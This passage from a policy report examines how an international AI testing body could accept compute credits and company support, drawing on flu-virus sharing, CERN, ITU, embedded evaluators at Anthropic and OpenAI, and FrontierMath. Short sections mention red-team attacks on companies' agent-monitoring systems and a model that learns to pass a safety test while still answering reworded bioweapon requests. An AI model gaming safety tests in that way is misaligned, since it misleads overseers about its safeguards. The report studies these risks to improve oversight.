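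The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) was much more favourable. It credits IMI's second phase with an approved Ebola vaccine and a new antibiotic combination. It puts private partners' contributions at €1.547 billion against €1.463 billion from the EU, or €1.06 for every public euro. The medical results are good evidence against the charge that IMI achieved little, but they don't show whether more work on malaria would have been a better use of the money. The €1.06 figure also depends on costs reported by the companies themselves.

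Cash would avoid most of these disputes. The original proposal for the law governing the EU's current research programme was that partners contribute mostly cash, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and EFPIA argued against this on IMI's board. By the end of 2024, IHI's private partners had contributed €63 million, of which only €4.1 million was cash. The Commission is considering reforms for 2028–2034, and the BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of medical societies, responded to its consultation in July.

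### Pledges from AI companies

In September 2024 the US government and eight technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI to help developing countries use AI. The table combines the pledges reported in Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* and Zafar's *US Announces $100 Million In AI Partnership With NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta*.

| Company | Amount | Purpose |
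|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million | Cloud credits |
| Anthropic | $1 million | Access to its Claude models |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Credits for its models, and a training academy |
| Google | $120 million | AI education |
| IBM | Up to $45 million by 2028 | Expertise and technology for environmental projects |
| Meta | Over $10 million | Support for open-source AI |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training |
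| Microsoft | $500 million | Free access for more than 30,000 non-profits |
| Microsoft | Over $12 billion | Data centres, connectivity and training |

The announced total was about $100 million, less than Google's pledge alone. Tech.co attributes the whole sum to the companies, while Zafar describes it as a mix of public and private money, including $33 million from the US government. Under either description, the total must leave out most of the pledges in the table. Microsoft's $12 billion belongs in a separate category because Microsoft presumably expects to earn money from its new data centres.

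These are all promises made at the launch. Judging what developing countries gained would require knowing how many credits each company issued, how many developers used them and for what. The American contribution has since become less certain because the Trump administration closed USAID, the aid agency that was to spend part of the $33 million.

The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource also relies on company support. When it began in January 2024, Nvidia pledged technology worth $30 million over two years and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, the pledges equal about 2% of the full programme's estimated cost of $2.6 billion. The pilot has since supported several hundred research projects, which shows demand for free computing. But the number of projects doesn't show how much of each pledge the researchers used, or what they would have bought without it.

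### What $100 million of credits is worth

The prices and quantities in this example are invented. A cloud provider gives $100 million in credits to a body that tests AI models. The credits expire after one year. The provider's list price is $4 an hour for one chip, so the credits buy 25 million hours. Each hour costs the provider $1.60, including a share of the cost of the chip and the building. The body could rent a similar chip elsewhere for $2 an hour.

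The body needs several months to hire engineers and adapt its software, so it uses only 15 million hours before the credits expire. It uses 8 million of them on tests that it would otherwise have paid for, and the other 7 million on extra tests that it runs because the chips are free.

| Method | All 25 million hours | The 15 million hours used |
|---|---|---|
| List price ($4) | $100 million | $60 million |
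| Provider's cost ($1.60) | $40 million | $24 million |
| Price elsewhere ($2) | $50 million | $30 million |
| What the body would have spent (8 million hours at $2) | – | $16 million |

The gift therefore saves the body $16 million, less than a sixth of the headline figure, and governments could reduce their dues by at most that amount. The extra tests also have some value, which could be $14 million or more if the body would have paid for them but lacked the cash, and is lower if it had the cash but preferred to spend it on other things.

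The provider's cost is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the main extra cost is electricity, perhaps 11 cents an hour, or $1.7 million in total. But if the provider turned away customers who would have paid $2 an hour, it gave up $30 million. An auditor can confirm from the company's books what the chips cost, but can't easily tell whether they would have stood idle.

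Expiry dates make a large difference to what credits are worth. If the credits lasted two years and the body again needed 8 million hours for its planned tests in the second year, it would save $32 million. Doubling the gift to $200 million with the same one-year limit might save it nothing extra, because it already left 10 million hours unused. A body negotiating with a provider should usually ask for a later expiry date before it asks for more credits.

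### When the credits run out

Free credits encourage a body to build everything around one provider. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, and software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes to run well on them. Even two providers with the same chips may have different systems for storing data, scheduling jobs and controlling access. If ten engineers on $150,000 a year need six months to move the body's software to another provider, their pay comes to $750,000, a small part of the $16 million saved, but the body may have to postpone tests while they work.

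Moving data can also cost money, since cloud providers often charge for taking it out. From January 2027, EU law will forbid them to charge customers for switching providers, which would help a body based in Europe.

The bigger problem is continuing the work that the credits supported after they end. The body in the example uses an average of 1.25 million hours a month, which would cost $5 million at the provider's list price or $2.5 million elsewhere. If governments had set aside the $16 million that the body would have spent without the gift, the body would have $1.3 million a month. It would have to cut its testing by almost half if it moved, and by nearly three-quarters if it stayed.

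Such a cut harms some projects more than others. The body can run fewer short tests, but a long training run is lost unless the engineers have saved its progress in a form that works on another system. A series that compares new models every few months may become less reliable if the set-up changes halfway through. If the company gave access to a model instead of chips, researchers can't repeat their earlier tests once the developer withdraws that version.

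A good agreement would let projects finish after the credits expire, or at least require six months' notice before the company ends its support. The body could also keep enough cash to pay for three months of planned tests. In the example, that is 2 million hours at $2 an hour, or $4 million.

Public supercomputers offer another kind of insurance. Bas and Acelas recommend that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, have its own computing fund on EuroHPC machines to evaluate them. An international body could ask its members for something similar, but this would work only for models the body can copy onto those machines, and most leading developers keep theirs on servers they control.

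### How to record the gift

The body should record credits only when it uses them, and at the amount it would otherwise have spent, which is $16 million in the example. It should also publish how many hours it used and how many expired, so that outsiders who disagree with its estimate can apply their own price. If a gift has no market price, such as access to an unreleased model, the accounts could list the model and the days of testing without a dollar value.

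This method has one loophole, which is that it can understate how much the body depends on a single company. Suppose the body collects $50 million in dues and no company may provide more than 25% of its total income. If one company's computing credits are recorded at $16 million, they make up 24% of income and meet the limit. But the body relies on 15 million hours of computing that would cost $30 million to replace, and at that price the company's share is 37.5%. The body should apply any limit on a single donor using the replacement price of everything it used.

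## What would companies get in return?

Companies could make two kinds of exchange with an AI body. A cloud provider could give it computing time in return for access to its research. A developer could let it test an unreleased model in return for an evaluation of that model.

Some companies, possibly including OpenAI, would both donate credits and submit their models for testing. If one contract covered both exchanges, a company might expect gentler treatment of its models in return for the credits, and outsiders would suspect such treatment even if it never happened.

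### Flu viruses in exchange for money and vaccines

The closest precedent for research access is probably the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Laboratories in more than 100 countries send flu viruses to a network that WHO coordinates, and manufacturers use those viruses to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members adopted the framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation.

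Under the framework, flu vaccine, drug and test manufacturers that use the network owe WHO an annual contribution. Together they owe half of the network's running costs, or about $28 million based on WHO's 2010 estimate of $56.5 million a year. A formula places companies in bands by their average sales of flu products, and those in higher bands pay more. WHO keeps up to 10% for administration. It spends 70% of the rest on preparing countries for a pandemic and saves 30% for responding to one.

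Companies have paid most of what they owe, more than $250 million since 2012, but some have paid late or not at all, and WHO can't fine them. The total they owe each year has also stayed at about $28 million. If it had risen with American consumer prices since 2010, it would now be over $40 million. An AI body that based company contributions on a fixed estimate of its costs would also lose income to inflation.

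A company that wants virus samples must also sign a contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The contracts should give WHO hundreds of millions of doses in a flu pandemic. But there hasn't been one since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let the vaccines leave the country.

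Any manufacturer that signs a contract can get the same viruses. Manufacturers pay even without exclusive access because they need the viruses in time to make a product. The framework's main weakness is that the contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, so a company that can build a virus from a published sequence may not need to sign. An AI body would have a similar problem if it charged companies for findings that it also published, because they could wait for publication instead of paying.

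In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement that would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Members left the details to an annex due by May 2026. Developing countries have pressed for binding contracts with companies that use samples or sequences, while drug companies and several rich countries have warned that strict conditions would slow research.

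Governments can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it, so no company owes anything under it yet. Bargaining over a single virus took four years, which suggests that an AI body should start with one or two narrow exchanges rather than a general treaty on company access.

### Companies and donors at CERN

Since 2001, companies such as Intel, Oracle and Siemens have contributed equipment, engineers' time and money for young researchers' salaries to CERN openlab, a partnership between CERN and technology companies. The partnership's research topics include data storage, networks, deep learning and quantum technologies, according to Digital Watch's *European Organization for Nuclear Research*.

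In return, the companies can test new products under conditions few customers could reproduce. CERN's main experiments now record a little under 3 petabytes of collision data a day, about as much as they once recorded in a month. A company that finds a fault there can fix it before selling the product more widely. CERN gets early use of the technology and can still publish what it learns, so neither side has much reason to demand secrecy.

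An AI body would find it harder to attract companies by offering them computing problems to work on, because the leading developers already have larger ones. It would need to offer something they lack, such as test data in languages that few of their staff speak, or experts on biological weapons whom governments would lend only to a neutral organisation.

Private donors have also given CERN money without buying research access. A fund created by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave $48 million to the Next Generation Triggers project, which uses AI to select the most interesting particle collisions. The five-year project began in January 2024, and CERN is sharing the results openly.

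In December 2025 CERN announced private pledges of €860 million, about $1 billion, for its proposed Future Circular Collider. The donors were the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the Schmidts' fund and two businessmen, John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN estimates that the first stage will cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, so the pledges would cover roughly 5% of that. The pledges are useful only if CERN's member states approve the collider, and a decision is not expected before about 2028.

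The pledges show that private donors will support international science on a large scale without getting priority access to the data. However, a particle collider has no obvious commercial rivals. AI companies compete directly with one another, and many potential donors own shares in them, so an AI body can't assume that a gift has no commercial motive.

### Paying for a seat at the ITU

Companies can become full members of one of the ITU's three sectors for at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year, a tenth of what a government pays for one contributory unit. An associate pays 10,600 francs and can take part in one study group. Small firms can join for 3,975 francs or less. Fees from companies and universities provide roughly a tenth of the ITU's income.

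Companies can download most finished ITU standards for free without joining. Members pay to see drafts, propose standards and argue about the wording. A company whose technology becomes part of a standard can earn far more than its membership fee, while a rival may have to redesign its products.

The ITU publishes its fees and charges companies of similar size alike, and a company can't buy a private standard. But the fee is a small part of the cost, because a company also needs engineers who can write proposals and attend meetings for years. This favours large firms. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, for example, have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition. Many developing countries adopt the ITU's standards, although few of their own companies help to write them.

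### Model access in exchange for an evaluation

Outside testers have examined AI models for years. OpenAI says it has used independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. In the second half of 2026, some evaluators began to work inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to deepen this access, and their agreements show what a developer might accept from an international body.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but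 it decides what information falls into them.

Even narrow categories can cover a lot. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

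Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A government that pays dues to an AI body may expect more than the committee got. But if every member can read an unredacted report, a company will worry that one of them will pass it to a rival in its own country. The founders could let a few of the body's cleared staff see the evidence, and give governments the conclusions with an account of what was left out. Some legislatures would object to funding work they can't inspect.

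OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Who pays | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR pays its staff; Anthropic provides tokens, equipment and desks | Redactions in agreed categories |
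| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring | METR takes no payment | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Unclear | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |
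| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of how models work internally | Unclear | Redactions and requests for delay |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

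The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models never reach the public. An international body that accepted this condition could warn the company's board about a dangerous model but could not warn the governments that pay the body's dues.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes these terms, including a promise that OpenAI won't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions essential to the deal.

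Critics expected more because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. An assessor that can't talk freely to staff is likely to miss problems that nobody wrote down.

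### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens are therefore a contribution in kind, and METR would have to replace some of them if a company ended the relationship.

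Donors make this independence possible. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could raise that much, and donors can lose interest. An international body could fund its testers from government dues, so they would need neither company fees nor philanthropy.

The staff costs would be modest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or slightly more than half a person-year. If a person-year costs $400,000 including overheads (an invented figure), the staff time cost about $210,000, close to the $200,000 that Curl suggested as a yearly audit fee. But the assessment covered one question at one company, and Anthropic provided the tokens for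 free.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a much larger commercial evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

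### What a company gains from an evaluation

An evaluation can find problems that the company missed. In two exercises this year, METR employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents (a Redwood Research employee joined the OpenAI exercise). Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and the companies got expert security testing without paying METR.

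Companies can also receive private reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and received a private report. Each company also had a say over which of its non-public information METR disclosed. Four competitors accepted the same exercise, which suggests that an international body could get several developers to agree to common terms.

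Finally, an evaluation can give the public a reason to believe a company's safety claims, but only if the evaluator is free to reach conclusions the company dislikes. The Goodfire arrangement does less for public trust because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but compares it to contract work.

The body could provide these benefits without also giving companies early access to its research. If it rewarded developers with early results for letting it test their models, a company could threaten to end the whole exchange. It would be cleaner to offer only the evaluation. If that doesn't persuade a developer, governments would have to require access by law.

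### What the body could offer for compute, staff or data

The body would have more freedom in the first exchange, where a company supports its research. In several cases, research access is useful even if every company gets it.

| Offer | Does exclusivity make it valuable? |
|---|---|
| Early results | Mostly yes, unless the company needs time to fix a flaw |
| Shared test sets | No; they are more useful when everyone uses them |
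| Facility time | No, but there is a limited amount to share |
| Joint projects | Partly; much of the value is in the work and the contacts |
| Licences | Sometimes, if turning the result into a product is expensive |

Giving contributors early access to results is the offer most likely to harm other companies. Suppose the body discovers a method that saves each of 20 developers $1 million a month (all the figures are invented). If it publishes at once, each developer saves $3 million in the first three months. If it tells only two contributors and publishes three months later, the other 18 miss out on $54 million in total. The two contributors still save $3 million each, the same as they would have with immediate publication, so all they gain from the delay is an advantage over their rivals.

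A defender of early access could reply that the method might not exist without the two companies' support, and that waiting three months for it is better than never having it. This argument is fair for a project that dues could never cover, but weak for one the body would have run anyway.

Safety flaws need a different rule. If researchers find a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, its developer should hear about it before the public does, so it has time to fix the problem. Any other developer whose model has the same flaw should get the same notice, whether or not it contributes to the body. The delay in publication is meant to protect users, and it ends when the fix is ready or after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

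Shared test sets are better suited to being offered widely. Chatham House, a British research institute, says a "CERN for AI" could supply public goods that private companies might produce too few of, including benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. If only three developers can use a benchmark, customers can't use it to compare those developers' models with everyone else's. Companies may still pay to help design one, for the same reason they pay to help write ITU standards.

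An AI body with a secure laboratory could let contributing companies buy time there at full cost for private work, while reserving most of the time for public research. Many publicly funded X-ray laboratories follow a similar rule. Companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost, while researchers who agree to publish can apply for free time, and scientists judge their applications on merit. The offer would appeal mainly to smaller companies, since the largest have better facilities of their own.

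Joint projects give a company contact with the body's researchers and some influence over what they study. They are easiest to justify when the result is public, as with most of CERN's work. The company's engineers will still learn things that never appear in the final paper, such as which approaches failed. The body can't remove this advantage over rivals without ending the collaboration, but it can reduce it by opening each project to any qualified company and publishing failed experiments.

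An exclusive licence makes sense when a company has to spend a lot before it can sell anything, as in drug development. A software tool for detecting dangerous behaviour usually needs much less investment, and a developer might not use it if a competitor held the licence. CERN put its World Wide Web software into the public domain in 1993, which let anyone build on it. An AI body could do the same with its safety tools. It could allow an exclusive licence only when no company will develop the product without one, and limit that licence's duration and purpose.

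### Small firms and poorer members

A flat fee for research access is easier for a large company to pay. A fee of $1 million is 0.001% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Sales bands like those in the flu framework would reduce this disparity. If both companies paid 0.01% of revenue, the larger would owe $10 million and the smaller $1,000.

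In-kind contributions are harder to scale to a firm's size, because a small firm has no spare data centre and may not be able to lend an engineer for a year. The body could accept other kinds of help, such as a specialised dataset, or admit small firms to projects without charge. Otherwise the companies with the most compute would see public research first, which would extend their lead.

Poorer members might have the same complaint that Indonesia had about flu samples. Suppose a Tanzanian university gives the body thousands of hours of recorded Swahili speech, which the body uses in a joint project with a large developer. The developer then sells a better voice assistant to Tanzanian clinics at full price, even though the university's recordings helped improve it.

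As a remedy, the flu framework suggests giving developers access only in return for commitments. A developer that used the recordings could choose among giving local researchers free use of the resulting model, reserving some capacity at a low price, and letting a local company adapt the model. The body would need to agree on these terms before sharing the data, because it would have little bargaining power afterwards. But if the terms are too demanding, the developer can buy recordings elsewhere.

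Member governments that pay dues should receive results no later than companies do. But sending early results to dozens of governments is almost the same as publishing them, since officials may share them with companies at home. So the body can't easily promise companies a long head start while treating its members fairly. Publishing to everyone on the same day would avoid the conflict but would lose some company support.

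### Training for the test

Early access to a test is more harmful than early access to other research, because it can make the test misleading. A company can train its model on the questions, or on very similar ones, and get a higher score without making the model more capable or safer. OpenAI's access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had funded, raised this concern.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a contributor's model could answer half of them without special training. If the company has seen 300 of the questions and trained the model to answer them all correctly, the model will get those 300 right and 350 of the other 700, for a score of 65%. It will rank above a competitor's model that answers 60% without that advantage.

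The error could be dangerous in a safety test. A model might learn to refuse the test's requests for help with a biological weapon, but still answer them when they are worded differently. The body would report that the safeguards work, and governments might allow a release they would otherwise have stopped.

The body can reduce this risk by publishing a test's purpose and some sample questions to everyone, while keeping the scored questions secret. It can also compare a model's results on old and new questions. In the example, a score of 100% on the 300 questions and 50% on the rest would be a strong sign that the model had been trained for the test, provided the two sets were equally difficult.

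Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing starts. If the body tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions. A contract can forbid this, but the body would struggle to detect a breach. Testing a copy on the body's computers would keep the questions private, but Chatham House reports concerns that copying models could harm companies' commercial interests and let the models spread before adequate testing. Developers are less likely to hand over copies of their more valuable models.

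For most commercial models, the body would probably have to run its tests on the company's servers and write new questions for each round. If a good question costs $300 to write and check (another invented figure), 1,000 questions would cost $300,000 per round, or $1.2 million a year for four rounds. The body could use the same questions for several developers only if it tested their models at about the same time, before any developer could train on the questions it had seen.

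## How can company support distort the body's work?

A company can influence a body it supports by funding work on some questions and not others, by asking to approve a report before publication, or by leaving staff unsure whether next year's credits will arrive. None of this requires bribing anyone or altering a result. Some of it has already happened in AI research. For the rest, the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared company-funded studies with independent ones, and from the tobacco industry, where lawsuits forced companies to hand over their files.

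### Choosing the questions

A donor that pays for a project usually has some say in its topic, as drug companies did in the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI). The body may then never study subjects that would embarrass the donor, even if all its findings are accurate.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for neglected subjects in 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It searched titles and abstracts for risks that matter once a product is in use, such as misinformation, medical use and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these subjects.

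Misinformation came up in 1.5% of the universities' papers and 0.5% of the companies'. Accuracy, which covers coding errors and false statements that a model presents as fact, came up in 0.8% of the universities' papers and 1.6% of the companies'. Customers complain about wrong answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. But the numbers are small (eight company papers on misinformation), and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

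A company can also shift the evidence by supporting scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose 20 teams study whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier (the numbers are invented). Ten run short experiments, which find harm a fifth of the time. The other ten follow teenagers for years and find harm three-fifths of the time. If each team completes one study, 8 of the 20 studies find harm. If a company then pays each of the short-experiment teams for four more studies, 16 of 60 find harm. The share has fallen from 40% to 27%, even though every scientist involved has been honest.

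An AI body could drift in the same way if it accepted compute credits for particular projects. Projects with free computing would go ahead while the others waited for money.

### Fear of losing the donor

Staff may soften a finding because they expect it to drive a donor away, even if the donor has never threatened to leave. Such softening is hard to study because it leaves no record. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, gets about a third of its funding from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) write in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that it has been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause. They concede that the funding may not be the reason, and an institute full of technical researchers might have been quiet anyway.

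Donors sometimes retaliate. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

Company support is most worrying when nobody else can replace it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access in 12 African projects that evaluated AI. It treats a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure were at most partly independent.

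That result follows partly from the definition of independence. Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can keep working, and criticise a model, without risking their access. The study therefore shows that many evaluators are dependent, but it doesn't show that any of them softened a finding.

### Control over publication

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had carried out under a confidentiality agreement. METR disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post", and it put the same note on an earlier report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This requirement goes further than a right to redact agreed categories of information, because it lets the company block the whole report. Lawyers may have good reasons to check for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is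 to protect the company's reputation.

METR's staff say that such reviews haven't changed their findings. After the evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Sato wrote that the published version left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable because METR hadn't intended the report as formal oversight. An international body's reports probably would be formal oversight, so the same reasoning would count against giving companies a right to approve them.

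Outsiders can't check Sato's account because they haven't seen the missing passages. But METR did tell its readers about the arrangement, whereas Epoch AI didn't at first tell its readers that OpenAI had paid for a benchmark.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, under strict instructions to keep the problems secret. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

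In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Many people had assumed that no AI company could see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI did have access to a large part of them, and that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from saying so until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

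Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

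The statement also says that the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This seems to differ from Besiroglu's account, though they could both be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor but not name it. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and an OpenAI employee denied that the company had used them to guide the model's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably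 with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

A company can benefit from such access without training on the problems. Its researchers can run each trial version of a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. Competitors that have to wait for Epoch AI's results can't do this. The secrecy also did harm, because some mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known who would see their work.

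One commenter on the post estimated from Epoch AI's job adverts that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is right, a body with $50 million in dues could have paid for it with at most 4% of one year's budget.

### Staff and future jobs

A company that lends an engineer to an AI body for a year will normally take the engineer back afterwards and decide on their next promotion. The engineer can know what the company would prefer without being told. The body's own staff can face similar pressure if they hope to work for a developer later, and developers pay far more than international organisations do.

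Such ties are already common in AI policy. In 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies helped pay for AI experts to work in US senators' offices. The money went through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so the experts didn't work for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute when it agreed to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected the institute's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them.

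The best evidence that companies use such ties deliberately comes from tobacco. In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the World Health Organization, asked a committee of experts to search internal documents that tobacco companies had released because of lawsuits in the United States. The committee reported its findings in *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

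The committee found that tobacco companies had paid consultants to serve their interests while those consultants held positions at the WHO. The companies sometimes hired former WHO or UN officials, or offered jobs to serving ones, to gain contacts. They secretly paid an adviser to a WHO committee on pesticide safety. They also obtained confidential documents, monitored meetings, and tried to cut the WHO's budget for tobacco control. A 1988 plan by Philip Morris's top executives listed 26 threats to the industry, with the WHO's tobacco programme first.

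The most expensive effort in the report's case studies was a multimillion-dollar campaign against a study of passive smoking and lung cancer by the WHO's cancer research agency. The companies relied on consultants who concealed their role. The committee believed the resulting misrepresentation of the study was still shaping public opinion in 2000.

The committee concluded that some of the companies' strategies had worked and others had failed, and it couldn't tell whether the rest had worked. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco denied the accusations and said the report misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. The WHO was not a neutral judge of attacks on itself, but the committee relied mainly on the companies' own papers.

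The comparison with AI has limits. Tobacco companies saw the WHO as an enemy and wanted it to be weak, while some AI companies may want a respected testing body, if only because its approval would be worth more. The inquiry is good evidence of how companies can infiltrate an international organisation, but not of how many donors would try.

### Do funders get better results?

The most thorough research on whether funding affects findings is in medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

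| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 76 of every 100 company-funded studies do. The reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that the true effect could be large in either direction.

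Company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means preventing patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the difference. The reviewers infer a bias that the usual quality checks don't detect. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's and otherwise run the trial perfectly. But companies choose which trials to fund, so part of the difference may arise because they mainly fund trials of products that are likely to work.

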